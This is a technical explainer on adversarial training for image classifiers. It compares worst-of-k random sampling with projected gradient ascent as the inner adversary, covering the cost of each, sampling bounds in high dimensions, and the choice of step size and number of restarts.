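# Random sampling versus gradient ascent as the inner adversary in adversarial training

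## What does the inner adversary do, and how do the two searches work?

Adversarial training means training a machine-learning model on altered inputs, found by searching for alterations that the current model handles badly. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers, after finding that a change too slight for a person to notice could make an accurate network give the wrong label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When they changed the colour values in each photograph by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, choosing the changes to mislead the network, accuracy fell to 3.5%. A network of the same design, trained throughout on photographs altered in this way, was 45.8% accurate on altered photographs, but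 only 87.3% accurate on unaltered ones. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, still count adversarial training among the most effective methods for making networks robust, and still have to deal with the loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

Ordinary training works on a model with adjustable weights θ and a loss L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the model's prediction for input x gets further from the right label y. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right label. Training lowers the average loss over the data by small steps against its gradient. Adversarial training puts a maximisation inside that average:

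min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ Δ of L(θ, G(x, δ), y) ]

Here E is the average over inputs and their labels, δ is an alteration, G(x, δ) is the altered input, and Δ is the perturbation set, which contains all the alterations allowed for a given input. The inner adversary is the search that tries to solve the "max" part for the current weights by finding the worst case, the alteration in Δ with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues trace objectives of this form back to the statistician Abraham Wald, and they point out that this one is attractive because no alteration in Δ can fool the model if the inner maximum is small. However, this guarantee holds only for the true maximum, and a search returns the worst alteration it finds, which may not be the worst in Δ.

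The function G comes from *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* by Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), who wanted to train for snow, fog and poor light as well as noise. Setting G(x, δ) = x + δ, with a limit ε on the size of every coordinate of δ, gives the pixel noise of the CIFAR-10 experiment. Setting G(x, δ) = R(δ)x, where R(δ) is a rotation matrix, rotates the picture by an angle δ. No formula describes snowfall, so for weather Robey and colleagues trained a second network to turn a clear photograph into a snowy one, with eight numbers between 0 and 1 controlling the result. Those eight numbers span a nuisance space, which is a set of parameters whose values change the input but not its correct label. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) uses no photographs. Its program uses 13 to 69 parameters for layout, lighting, shape and pose to draw a scene and work out its correct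 label, and the adversary searches over whole scenes.

In every version, the label must stay correct everywhere in Δ. Mądry and colleagues note that if each pixel may move by more than half its range, an adversary can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, so we can conclude nothing about the classifier from a high loss. For the same reason, Nugent and Deng limit how much of a chair other furniture may hide, because a person could not recognise the chair either if only its legs were visible.

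For a search, these cases differ mostly in their number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so pixel noise has 3,072 coordinates. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied rotations of up to 30° combined with horizontal and vertical shifts of up to 3 pixels, which take only three numbers to describe. With so few dimensions, they could use a regular grid of 31 angles and 5 values for each shift, and evaluate all 775 points. In pixel space, a grid with only two values per coordinate would have 2³⁰⁷² points, a 925-digit number.

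### Worst-of-k sampling

The simplest inner adversary draws alterations at random and keeps the one that hurts most. For one training image x with label y, it goes like this:

1. Draw δ₁, …, δₖ independently and uniformly from Δ.
2. Compute the loss L(θ, G(x, δᵢ), y) for each draw.
3. Keep the draw with the highest loss; call it δ̂.
4. Take an ordinary training step on the pair G(x, δ̂) and y.

With k = 1, there is only one draw to choose from, so the method is ordinary random data augmentation. As k grows, it approaches grid search. Engstrom and colleagues trained with k = 10. No draw depends on the losses of earlier draws, unlike in the adaptive gradient-free search that Nugent and Deng use, where later samples shift towards regions where earlier losses were high.

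Sampling is a much stronger adversary when it selects the worst draw for each image than when it selects one set of draws for a whole minibatch (the group of images that share a weight update). Robey and colleagues describe the first method, but their pseudocode uses the second, summing the loss over the minibatch and keeping the set of draws with the highest total. This is weaker because high and low losses partly cancel in the sum. If losses vary independently from image to image and roughly follow a bell curve, the highest loss among ten draws for a single image lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, whereas picking the highest-loss set out of ten for a batch of 64 raises the typical image's loss by only about 0.2 standard deviations. Two experiments that both report k = 10 may therefore have used very different adversaries. Robey and colleagues also tried training on all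 k draws, which lowers the average loss over Δ instead of the worst.

### Gradient ascent

The other search starts from one alteration and improves it. The gradient of the loss with respect to δ gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows it repeatedly:

1. Choose a random starting point δ₀ in Δ.
2. For t = 0, …, T − 1, set δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · sign(∇L(δₜ)) ), where ∇L(δₜ) is the gradient of the loss with respect to δ at δₜ.
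3. Take an ordinary training step on G(x, δ_T) and y.

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which maps any point outside Δ to the nearest point in Δ. Cevher (2023) notes in *Mathematics of Data* that the usual name, projected gradient descent, is a misnomer because the procedure performs gradient ascent.

For pixel noise with a limit ε on every coordinate, projection is clipping. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a colour value that starts at +5 and has a positive gradient throughout moves to +7 on the first step and is clipped from +9 to +8 on the second. Nuisance parameters with a lower and an upper bound are as easy to clip as pixels. For other shapes of Δ, projection can be harder. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that most ways of measuring the distance between images have no formula for the projection, so PGD can't be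 used with them.

The sign in step 2 discards the size of each gradient component and keeps its direction. This is the right thing to do under a limit per coordinate. Near the current point the loss changes by about g · s for a small step s, where g is the gradient, and if no coordinate of s may exceed α, the largest possible value of g · s is α times the sum of the absolute values of g. The step α · sign(g) attains it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes this reasoning to its limit, with one step of full size from the unaltered input:

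δ = ε · sign(∇L(0))

FGSM would find the exact worst case if the loss were linear over all of Δ. Where the loss is curved, the gradient at the starting point gives little information about the loss at the far edge of Δ, and training against this single step alone can make robustness collapse suddenly.

Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8 for CIFAR-10. These steps cover up to 14 units, enough to get from the centre of the set to its edge but less than the 16 needed to cross it. They gave each image one random start per update and saw no benefit in restarting several times within a batch, since the next pass through the data brings a new start. In nuisance space, Engstrom and colleagues took 200 steps, each 1% of a parameter's range, from a random angle and shift, while Robey and colleagues stepped along the raw gradient, without taking its sign, and always started from δ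 = 0.

### What each search needs, and what it costs

Worst-of-k needs only loss values, so the model can be a black box and G can be any program that returns an altered input with its label. Gradient ascent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to δ, which means differentiating through both the network and G. For pixel noise, differentiating through G is trivial because the altered input changes exactly as δ does. For rotations it took some work because a rotated pixel lands between grid positions, so Engstrom and colleagues used an interpolation routine that blends neighbouring pixels smoothly and has a derivative in the angle.

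Some generators give gradient ascent no useful derivative. In the hardest chair scenes of Nugent and Deng, a parameter selects one cell of a 16 × 16 floor grid, and the program puts the object in the nearest free cell. A tiny change in that parameter leaves the object in place unless it crosses a threshold, where the object jumps to another cell. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no information about where a harder position lies, but a random draw can still land in another cell.

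The natural unit of computation is a pass through the network. A forward pass computes the loss for an input, and a backward pass computes derivatives of that loss. An ordinary training update uses one of each. Worst-of-k adds k forward passes for the search, while each step of gradient ascent adds a forward and a backward pass. The table gives the totals for ten draws and ten steps, and its last column compares them with ordinary training, assuming that forward and backward passes take equally long.

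| Training method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, or one random alteration | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Worst-of-10 | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Engstrom and colleagues save one forward pass by reusing the result for the winning draw, and they too put the slowdown of worst-of-10 at roughly six. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward one, a common rule of thumb, worst-of-10 takes a little over four times as long as ordinary training. PGD still takes eleven times as long, because each of its steps has the same mix of passes as an ordinary update. An efficient implementation of PGD is somewhat faster, since the attack needs no derivatives for the weights. A fair comparison would therefore compare ten gradient steps with twenty or thirty random draws, not ten.

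Counting passes leaves out parallelism and the time it takes to run G. The k draws are independent, so a graphics processor with spare capacity can evaluate them at the same time, while gradient steps must run one after another. Both searches call G once per draw or step. Nugent and Deng had to design their generators for speed to produce between 320 and 8,700 scenes per second on one graphics card, and a slower renderer could easily take more time than the network.

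### Why a poor search can mislead the weights

Both algorithms end with a training step that treats the chosen alteration as fixed. Strictly, it is not fixed: with slightly different weights, a slightly different alteration would be the worst one. A theorem that John Danskin proved in the 1960s explains why this can be ignored. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss on one image. If Δ is closed and bounded, the loss has a continuous gradient in θ, and a single alteration δ* attains the maximum, then

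∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, G(x, δ*), y), with δ* held constant and both gradients taken with respect to θ.

Once the search finds the worst alteration, the gradient of the loss on that altered input, with the alteration held fixed, is the gradient of the worst-case loss, so there is no need to differentiate through the search.

Real networks do not quite meet the conditions. Several alterations may tie for the worst, and Mądry and colleagues mistakenly stated as a corollary that stepping against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss, so long as that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that such a step can raise the loss instead, whatever the learning rate. Cevher, one of the co-authors, teaches a one-dimensional counterexample. The weight is θ, the alteration δ ranges from −1 to 1, and the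 loss is θδ, so the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ ties, and an adversary may return δ = 1. The gradient there is 1, so the update moves θ below zero and |θ| goes up. The original proof had shown that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient. Mądry and colleagues took this to mean that it falls in the opposite direction, but in this example it rises in both directions from θ = 0.

This probably doesn't matter much in practice, though that is unclear. Latorre and colleagues built a method that combines several maximisers into a true descent direction, and it gained robustness faster than PGD early in training on CIFAR-10. But for networks with the now standard ReLU units and batch normalisation, plain PGD training still did better, and they say current theory cannot explain why.

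A search that misses the maximum is the more serious problem. Liang and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has one weight, θ, and whose loss at an altered input x′ between −1 and 1 is max(θx′, 0)². At θ = 1, the worst case is x′ = 1, where the loss is 1 and its gradient with respect to θ is 2, so training should shrink θ. But the slope in x′ is 0 at x′ = 0, and an adversary that stops there returns a loss of 0 and a weight gradient of 0. Training then halts, and the network remains vulnerable.

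The two searches fail in different ways on the same toy problem. The loss is flat for every x′ below zero, so gradient ascent from a uniformly random start never moves half the time. Otherwise it climbs to the maximum at x′ = 1. Ten random draws all miss the sloping half only once in 1,024 attempts, but the best draw typically lies near 0.87, where the loss is 0.75 and the weight gradient is 1.5 instead of 2. Sampling therefore gives a slightly weak update nearly every time, while gradient ascent gives either the full update or none. This comparison favors sampling because the problem has only one dimension.

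Mądry and colleagues defend approximate searches by noting that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region around it. Danskin's theorem applies to that region, so the update makes progress against an adversary confined there. The argument fits worst-of-k even better, because the kept draw is the exact worst case among the k points drawn and, barring ties, the weight update uses the exact gradient of the loss at that worst point. Training then lowers the expected worst loss among k draws, a well-defined quantity that can be far below the true worst-case loss.

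Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, tried to measure how much the quality of the inner solution matters. Their score takes the gradient at the point where the search stopped and computes how much further the loss could rise within Δ if it were linear from there on. A score of zero means that gradient ascent can make no further progress. Low scores late in training went with more robust networks. Early in training, they were unnecessary and even harmful. Replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 passes through the data gave a more robust final model than using PGD throughout. The score is local, so it can miss a higher loss elsewhere in Δ. At the bad stopping point x′ = 0 in the toy network, the gradient and the score are both zero, even though the worst case is at the other end.

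### Three ways of keeping score

Claims that one search beats the other can rest on different measurements. The most direct is the loss that an attack finds on a fixed model, which tests the search alone. Any alteration the attack finds belongs to Δ, so the highest loss found is a lower bound on the worst case. Nugent and Deng limit their claims to an "evaluation worst case", which they define as the highest error that one fixed search procedure finds.

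Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a trained model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack used for scoring need not be the one used in training, and the figure means little unless the scoring attack is known. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. For example, the same CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20. Loss and accuracy can also disagree about which attack is stronger. Cevher gives the example of a four-class classifier and a picture of a dog. One alteration to the picture produces probabilities of 49% dog and 51% cat, so the label is wrong. Another produces 26% dog and 24 or 25% for each of the other classes, so the label is right, but the cross-entropy is nearly twice as high (1.35 against 0.71). An adversary that maximises the loss would choose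 the second alteration and find no error.

Accuracy on naturally shifted data involves no adversary at test time. Robey and colleagues train with generated snow or fog, then count correct answers on a separate set of images taken in bad conditions. Nugent and Deng use Adversarial Domain Randomization to distinguish this measure from their own. That earlier method trains against the worst settings of a simulator but reports average performance in a target domain. Such a score depends on how closely G resembles the real variation and how often hard conditions occur in the test set. An inner adversary that finds rare and extreme settings may well reach higher losses than the other adversary and still produce a model that is less accurate in ordinary snow.

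## How many random samples does it take to come near the worst case?

A few hundred random draws are enough to find a perturbation with a higher loss than 99% of the others, however many dimensions the perturbation set has. But that loss may still be far below the maximum, and the number of draws needed to close the gap can grow exponentially with the dimension.

### The rank guarantee

Let q be a share of the perturbation set Δ, such as the worst 1%. One uniform draw misses the worst share q with probability 1 − q. The draws are independent, so all k of them miss it with probability (1 − q)^k, and worst-of-k finds at least one alteration in the worst share q with probability

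1 − (1 − q)^k

With k = 10 draws, the chance of reaching the worst tenth of Δ is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. Reaching the worst hundredth with 95% confidence takes 299 draws, the smallest k for which 0.99^k is below 0.05. For a small share q, 95% confidence takes about 3/q draws, so a share ten times smaller needs ten times as many. On average, a fraction 1/(k + 1) of Δ is still worse than the worst alteration found, or about 9% for worst-of-10.

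The same reasoning is also used to tune hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that a developer fixes before training. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) traces random search for a global optimum to work by Brooks in 1958. *Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization for Kernel Ridge Regression* (2018) uses the formula to show that 50 random draws have a better than 90% chance of hitting a target region that fills 5% of the space.

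The formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or the shape of the loss. It holds for three pose parameters, for 3,072 pixel values, and for a scene generator whose output jumps when a parameter crosses a threshold. However, the share of Δ that a type of image takes up depends on how the parameters map to images. If a snow generator uses nine tenths of a parameter's range for light flurries, blizzards make up at most a tenth of Δ, even if they cause nearly all of the model's errors.

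### Why a high rank can go with a low loss

The guarantee depends on the order of the losses, not their size. Suppose that an alteration has one parameter u between 0 and 1, and compare two possible losses, u and u¹⁰⁰⁰. Both rise with u, so they put all alterations in the same order, and both have a maximum of 1. The largest u in 299 uniform draws has a median of about 0.9977. At that value, the first loss is almost at its maximum, but the second is only about 0.1.

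In several dimensions, high losses can easily occupy a very small share of Δ. Suppose a model fails only when every one of D parameters lies in a particular tenth of its range, for example when the light is low, the camera is tilted and the object is near the edge. With three parameters, the failures fill a thousandth of Δ, and about 3,000 draws find one with 95% confidence. With 25 parameters, they fill only 10⁻²⁵ of Δ. The rank formula still holds, but no practical number of draws would be likely to find a failure.

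### Covering a smooth loss

A guarantee about the loss itself needs some limit on how fast the loss can change. The usual one is a Lipschitz constant L, which means that moving a distance r changes the loss by at most L · r. Let Δ be the unit cube in D dimensions, so that each parameter runs from 0 to 1. Divide every axis into m equal parts and evaluate the loss at the centre of each of the m^D cells. The worst case lies in one of those cells, at most half a diagonal, √D/(2m), from its centre. The highest loss found therefore falls short of the maximum by at most L√D/(2m). To come within η, it is enough to take m = L√D/(2η), rounded up, which makes the number of points about

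(L√D / 2η)^D

A grid with ten points per axis requires 1,000 evaluations when D = 3 and 10²⁵ when D = 25. Nugent and Deng's fastest generator, which has 25 parameters, would take about 36 trillion years to draw the larger grid. That grid could also fall further short of the worst case, by up to 0.25L compared with 0.09L in three dimensions, because its cells have longer diagonals.

Random draws do somewhat worse than a grid, because they leave gaps in some places and crowd together in others. Malherbe and Vayatis (2017), in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions*, give a bound that applies to k uniform draws. On the unit cube, with probability at least 1 − p, the shortfall is at most

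L√D · (ln(1/p) / k)^(1/D)

Shrinking the cube towards the worst case until its diagonal is η/L gives a smaller cube that still lies inside the original. Every point in the smaller cube has a loss within η of the maximum, and it fills a share (η/(L√D))^D of the original volume. By the rank guarantee, landing at least one random draw in it with 95% confidence takes about 3 · (L√D/η)^D draws, which is 3 · 2^D times the number of points in the grid. *Every Call is Precious* (2025) uses the same bound to analyse an adaptive search that does not need L in advance.

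A cleverer search cannot avoid exponential growth in the number of evaluations for every smooth loss. Malherbe and Vayatis show that no search based on loss values can guarantee an expected shortfall that shrinks faster than k^(−1/D), where k is the number of evaluations and D is the number of dimensions. Halving the guaranteed shortfall therefore takes 2^D times as many evaluations, which is 8 times as many in three dimensions and 34 million times as many in 25. The losses used to prove this limit are nearly constant apart from one narrow spike, and Malherbe and Vayatis acknowledge that such functions are of little practical interest. Gradients would not help with these losses either, because the slope is zero away from the spike.

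Malherbe and Vayatis also analyse a search that uses L to skip points that cannot beat the best one so far. If the loss falls steadily away from a single peak, the gap between the best point found and the peak loss shrinks exponentially with the number of evaluations. But the guarantee contains a constant of (2√D)^D, which is again 10²⁵ for D = 25.

Real networks can have small failure regions, even in few dimensions. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) examined a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network is small enough for exact verification, so they knew that 172 of 500 safety properties could be violated. They drew 10¹⁰ uniform samples for each property and found no violation for 8 of the 172. That many samples would miss a region filling more than 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the space less than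 5% of the time, so the missed regions were probably smaller. A six-dimensional cube filling 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the space would still span 2.6% of the range of each input. An adaptive search, which repeatedly kept the worst tenth of its samples and explored around them, found violations of all 172 properties.

### A linear model with 3,072 pixel values

Covering protects against the most awkward loss that the Lipschitz constant allows. With enough dimensions, uniform sampling also fails on the simplest one. Take a linear model and the pixel noise of the CIFAR-10 experiments, in which each of d = 3,072 colour values may move by up to ε. Suppose that all colour values matter equally, so that moving any of them by one unit in its harmful direction raises the loss by w. An alteration δ then raises the loss by

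w · (s₁δ₁ + s₂δ₂ + … + s_dδ_d)

where sᵢ is +1 or −1, depending on which direction is harmful. The maximum is wεd, when every colour value moves by the full ε in its harmful direction. Because the loss is linear, one FGSM step reaches this maximum exactly.

A uniform draw moves about half of the colour values in the direction that lowers the loss, so most of the effects cancel. Each term of the sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of wε/√3. The sum therefore has a standard deviation of wε√(d/3), which is 32wε for d = 3,072. Since the maximum is 3,072wε, a typical draw changes the loss by about 1% of the maximum, up or down. Half the maximum is 48 standard deviations above the mean.

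Hoeffding's inequality, a limit on how often a sum of independent, bounded quantities strays far from its average, turns this into a number of draws. Here the chance that one draw reaches a fraction c of the maximum is at most

exp(−c²d / 2)

For c = 1/2 this is exp(−384), so reaching even half the maximum takes at least about 10¹⁶⁷ draws on average. The inequality requires only that the moves be independent and average zero, so it also applies to a sampler that always moves every colour value by the full ε and chooses the signs at random. The bound is very loose for uniform draws, and accounting for their smaller spread raises the count to about 10⁵⁰⁰.

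The table compares the two meanings of "near" in this model. The second column follows from the rank formula, and the third gives the median result of worst-of-k.

| Random draws | Worst share of Δ reached with 95% confidence | Rise in loss, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1.6% |
| 299 | 1% | 3% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 5% |
| 1 billion | 0.0000003% | 6.3% |

The best of a billion random draws ranks extremely high among the perturbations in Δ, but it is still a weak attack because nearly all of them have almost no effect.

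In the same model, random sampling works much better with fewer dimensions. With three equally weighted parameters, one draw in 14 reaches half the maximum, so ten draws succeed about half the time. With 25 parameters, one draw in about 280,000 does. That is too many draws for a search repeated at every training step, but feasible for a one-off test and far fewer than the 10²⁵ points of the grid. Sampling is much more effective when the loss rises steadily across the whole of Δ than when it has a narrow spike.

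Equal weights are the hardest case for sampling. In general, (Σ|wᵢ|)² / Σwᵢ² replaces d in the Hoeffding bound and acts as a count of the coordinates that matter. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, this effective dimension is about 1,960 instead of 3,072, and reaching half the maximum takes at least about 10¹⁰⁶ draws. If three colour values carry nearly all the weight, the effective dimension is close to 3 and sampling works well.

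Worst-of-k fails here more because it doesn't use the results of earlier draws than because it lacks gradients. A search would find the right sign for every colour value in 3,073 evaluations if it changed one value at a time and checked whether the loss rose.

### Random and worst-case noise in real networks

A network's loss is nonlinear, so the linear figures could be badly off, but the measurements suggest that they are a good guide to the scale of the gap for ordinary image classifiers.

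Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the smallest change to an input that alters a network's label with the smallest such change that is a combination of m random directions in the d-dimensional input space. They measured size by Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes), not by the largest change to any pixel. For a linear classifier, they proved that the restricted change must be about √(d/m) times longer. With m = 1, the attacker can choose only how far to move along one random line, and the factor is about √d, or 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

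They then tested the formula on four combinations of network and data set, including two large networks trained on ImageNet, whose photographs have many more pixels than CIFAR-10's images. When m was a hundredth of d, the formula predicted a factor of 10, and the measured averages, each over 1,000 images, were between 10.4 and 11. They didn't test a single random direction. The proof for curved boundaries covers that case, but it requires the boundary between two classes to be extremely flat, and the curvature that Fawzi and colleagues estimated from two-dimensional slices met this condition only down to about m = d/1,000. For uniform noise over the whole pixel cube, *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) proves the same √d scaling for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights.

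Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested fully random noise. They added an independent, bell-curve amount with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and recorded the share μ of noisy copies that the network misclassified. If the boundary is flat, the nearest misclassified image lies at a distance of

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. In three dimensions a typical noise vector of this kind has a length of 0.17, comparable to that distance. In 3,072 dimensions its length is 5.54, so the nearest error is 24 times closer to the original than the noisy copies are.

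For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which each test image reached a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to what a flat decision boundary would predict. In one ImageNet example, the network mistook 0.1% of noisy copies, at a typical distance of 31.4, for a miniature poodle. The flat-boundary formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. When PGD could target any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024, more than a thousand times closer than the noisy copies.

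These results show why random sampling is a weak inner adversary under a tight pixel limit. If the noise in the example with the nearest error at 0.23 were shrunk until its typical length was twice that distance, a flat boundary would misclassify fewer than one noisy copy in 10¹⁶⁶. Noise of that length could reach an error if it pointed in the right direction, but it almost never does.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues apply to classifiers, holds for boundaries of any shape. It implies that if a share μ of noisy copies is misclassified, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. So if random noise can find errors, there must also be smaller, deliberate changes that cause errors. But a network can have errors very close to an image even when random noise almost never finds any. It also matters that the model changes in response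 to the inner adversary's attacks during training. Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed furthest from the flat-boundary prediction, with errors further away than its performance in noise implied. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits did not follow the pattern at all, becoming more robust to small attacks without improving in noise.

When the decision boundary is curved, errors can also be close to most inputs even though random sampling almost never finds them. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, describe an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which a network had to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. The network's decision boundary was an ellipsoid. Its estimated error rate on random points from the two spheres was about 10⁻²⁰, yet about half of those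 points had an error within a distance of 0.18. Głuch and Urbanke argue that an attacker who chooses queries adaptively, but sees only the predicted labels, needs at least on the order of d queries, where d is the dimension, to achieve half the success of an attacker who knows the network completely. The actual number of queries may be higher, but this minimum grows in proportion to the dimension, not exponentially.

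The gap also appears in trained models. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models, measuring each model's accuracy under gradient attacks and the share of random perturbations it classified correctly. Some methods trained on random noise, including one that concentrates on the worst part of a random sample for each image, much as worst-of-k does. In most cases, training against gradient attacks gave better results on both measures, with little or no extra computation. Training on random noise generally didn't protect as well against gradient attacks, though it preserved more accuracy on unaltered images. So random search is often not the best inner adversary, even when the only goal is robustness to random noise in pixel space.

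### What a finite search can establish

With enough draws, uniform sampling will come within any chosen margin of the worst case under mild conditions. Nugent and Deng prove this for scene generators whose output may jump, as when an object moves from one floor cell to another. They assume that the network and the error measure are continuous, and that the parameter cube divides into finitely many regions of non-zero volume, with a continuous generator inside each. Then, for any margin, there is a region of positive volume where every scene's loss is within that margin of the maximum. By the rank formula, the chance that n uniform draws all miss this region goes to zero as n grows.

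The proof covers any search that eventually visits every part of the space. Nugent and Deng verify that uniform sampling does this, as do two adaptive methods, DIRECT-L and TuRBO. DIRECT-L keeps dividing the space into smaller boxes, while TuRBO searches around its best point and restarts elsewhere when it stalls. The proof does not cover CMA-ES, the adaptive search they use for training. Malherbe and Vayatis show that covering the space is also necessary for loss functions with a finite but unknown Lipschitz constant, because a search that leaves some region unexplored will fail on some function in this class.

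None of this says how large n must be. Nugent and Deng prove that the highest loss found can still jump after any number of queries, by an amount arbitrarily close to the largest possible error. Their argument is short:

1. Choose any budget T and run the search on a model whose loss is zero everywhere, with the random seed fixed.
2. Pick a small region that none of the first T queries touched.
3. Construct a second model whose loss is high inside that region and zero elsewhere.

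The search gets the same results from both models for its first T queries, so it makes the same choices. Even if the highest loss found stays flat over many queries, the search may not yet have found the worst case. Malherbe and Vayatis prove a similar result for losses with a finite but unknown Lipschitz constant. For any search and any budget, some such loss makes the shortfall arbitrarily large with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

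A known Lipschitz constant would rule out such surprises, but only with as many samples as the covering count requires. Nugent and Deng say they cannot assume one for their generators, and a loss that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant.

The rank guarantee still holds because it does not require smoothness. After n uniform draws on a fixed model, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3/n of Δ has a higher loss than the worst draw. For a million draws, that is about three scenes in a million, but the guarantee does not limit how high the loss on those scenes can be. In Nugent and Deng's tests, adaptive searches with the same budget found much higher losses than a million uniform draws did.

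## How many gradient steps and restarts does it take in pixel space?

Training an image classifier against pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0–255 scale usually takes about ten gradient steps per attack, from one random start. Evaluations use 20 to 1,000 steps. So few steps are enough to search 3,072 dimensions because the loss is often close to linear over such a small perturbation set, and one gradient therefore gives a good direction for every colour value at once.

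### Curvature and the number of steps

FGSM finds the exact worst case, a corner of Δ, if the slope of the loss with respect to each colour value keeps the same sign throughout Δ. The slopes can vary in size, so the loss doesn't have to be linear. Further steps help only if some slopes change sign within Δ, and the curvature of the loss determines how soon they do.

Suppose a single colour value may change by up to ε = 8, and changing it by δ raises the loss by δ − δ²/10. The loss peaks at δ = 5, where the rise is 2.5. FGSM overshoots to δ = 8, where the rise is only 1.6. Gradient steps of size 2 move δ to 2, 4, 6, 4, 6 and so on, and the rise is 2.4 at both 4 and 6. Two steps therefore reach 96% of the maximum, and more steps of the same size do not improve on that. If ε were 4, the peak would lie outside the allowed range, and FGSM would find the maximum within it.

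*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound that holds in any number of dimensions. If the gradient changes by at most a tenth of its length during a step along it, the step achieves at least 90% of the change it would achieve on a linear function. With constant curvature, the gradient changes in proportion to the distance moved, so a smaller ε makes a single step more accurate. Mądry and colleagues saw this in practice when FGSM, at small ε, often found alterations close to those that PGD found.

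### Choosing the step size

In T steps of size α, no colour value can move further than Tα. A random start may put it at the wrong edge of its range, 2ε away from where it should be. If the loss is linear and the starting point is uniformly random, PGD achieves on average a share

r − r²/4, with r = Tα/ε

of the maximum rise in loss, for r up to 2. Beyond that, it always reaches the maximum. The table applies this to ten steps with ε = 8.

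| Step size α | Greatest distance covered | Average share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 53% |
| 1 | 10 | 86% |
| 2 | 20 | 100% |

Ten steps of 0.25 take ten times as much computation as FGSM and have less than a third of its effect on this loss. The 7 steps of 2 that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 have 98% of FGSM's effect. A common rule sets the step size α to 2.5ε/T, where T is the number of steps, so that every colour value can cross its whole allowed range of 2ε with 0.5ε to spare. For ten steps and ε = 8, the rule gives α = 2.

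*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) shows that PGD can be weaker than FGSM when its steps are too small, though the tests used records of network traffic instead of images. The paper scores an attack by the model's accuracy averaged over a range of ε up to 0.3, so a lower score means a stronger attack. FGSM scored 0.713. PGD with ten steps scored 0.761 at a step size of 0.01, 0.724 at 0.02, and 0.679 at 0.05, so it was stronger than FGSM only at the largest of these step sizes. The paper attributes this to the way it rescales tabular data, but distance alone could explain it. Ten steps of 0.02 cover only 0.2, less than the largest ε, while ten steps of 0.05 cover 0.5.

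Steps can also be too large. In the curved example, steps of 8 alternate between δ = 8 and δ = 0, where the loss doesn't rise. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, tested ten-step PGD with ε = 8/255, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attack computed alterations on a group of detectors and tried them on one outside the group. It succeeded 64.8% of the time with steps of 0.01, 57.6% with steps of 0.03 and 40.1% with steps of 0.05, which are larger than ε.

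### The loss plateau and 100,000 restarts

Mądry and colleagues provided the foundational evidence that gradient ascent works on real networks. They tested networks with and without adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When they ran PGD on the same image from 20 uniformly random starts, the loss rose consistently and levelled off after a small number of steps. For five images from each data set, they then ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each image until the loss levelled off. The final losses for each image and network fell in a narrow range without outliers.

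The searches ended at different alterations, which were about as far apart as random points in Δ and lay in nearly perpendicular directions from the original image. On a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss of a random alteration. The loss therefore seems to have many separate peaks of similar height, in which case one start does nearly as well as many.

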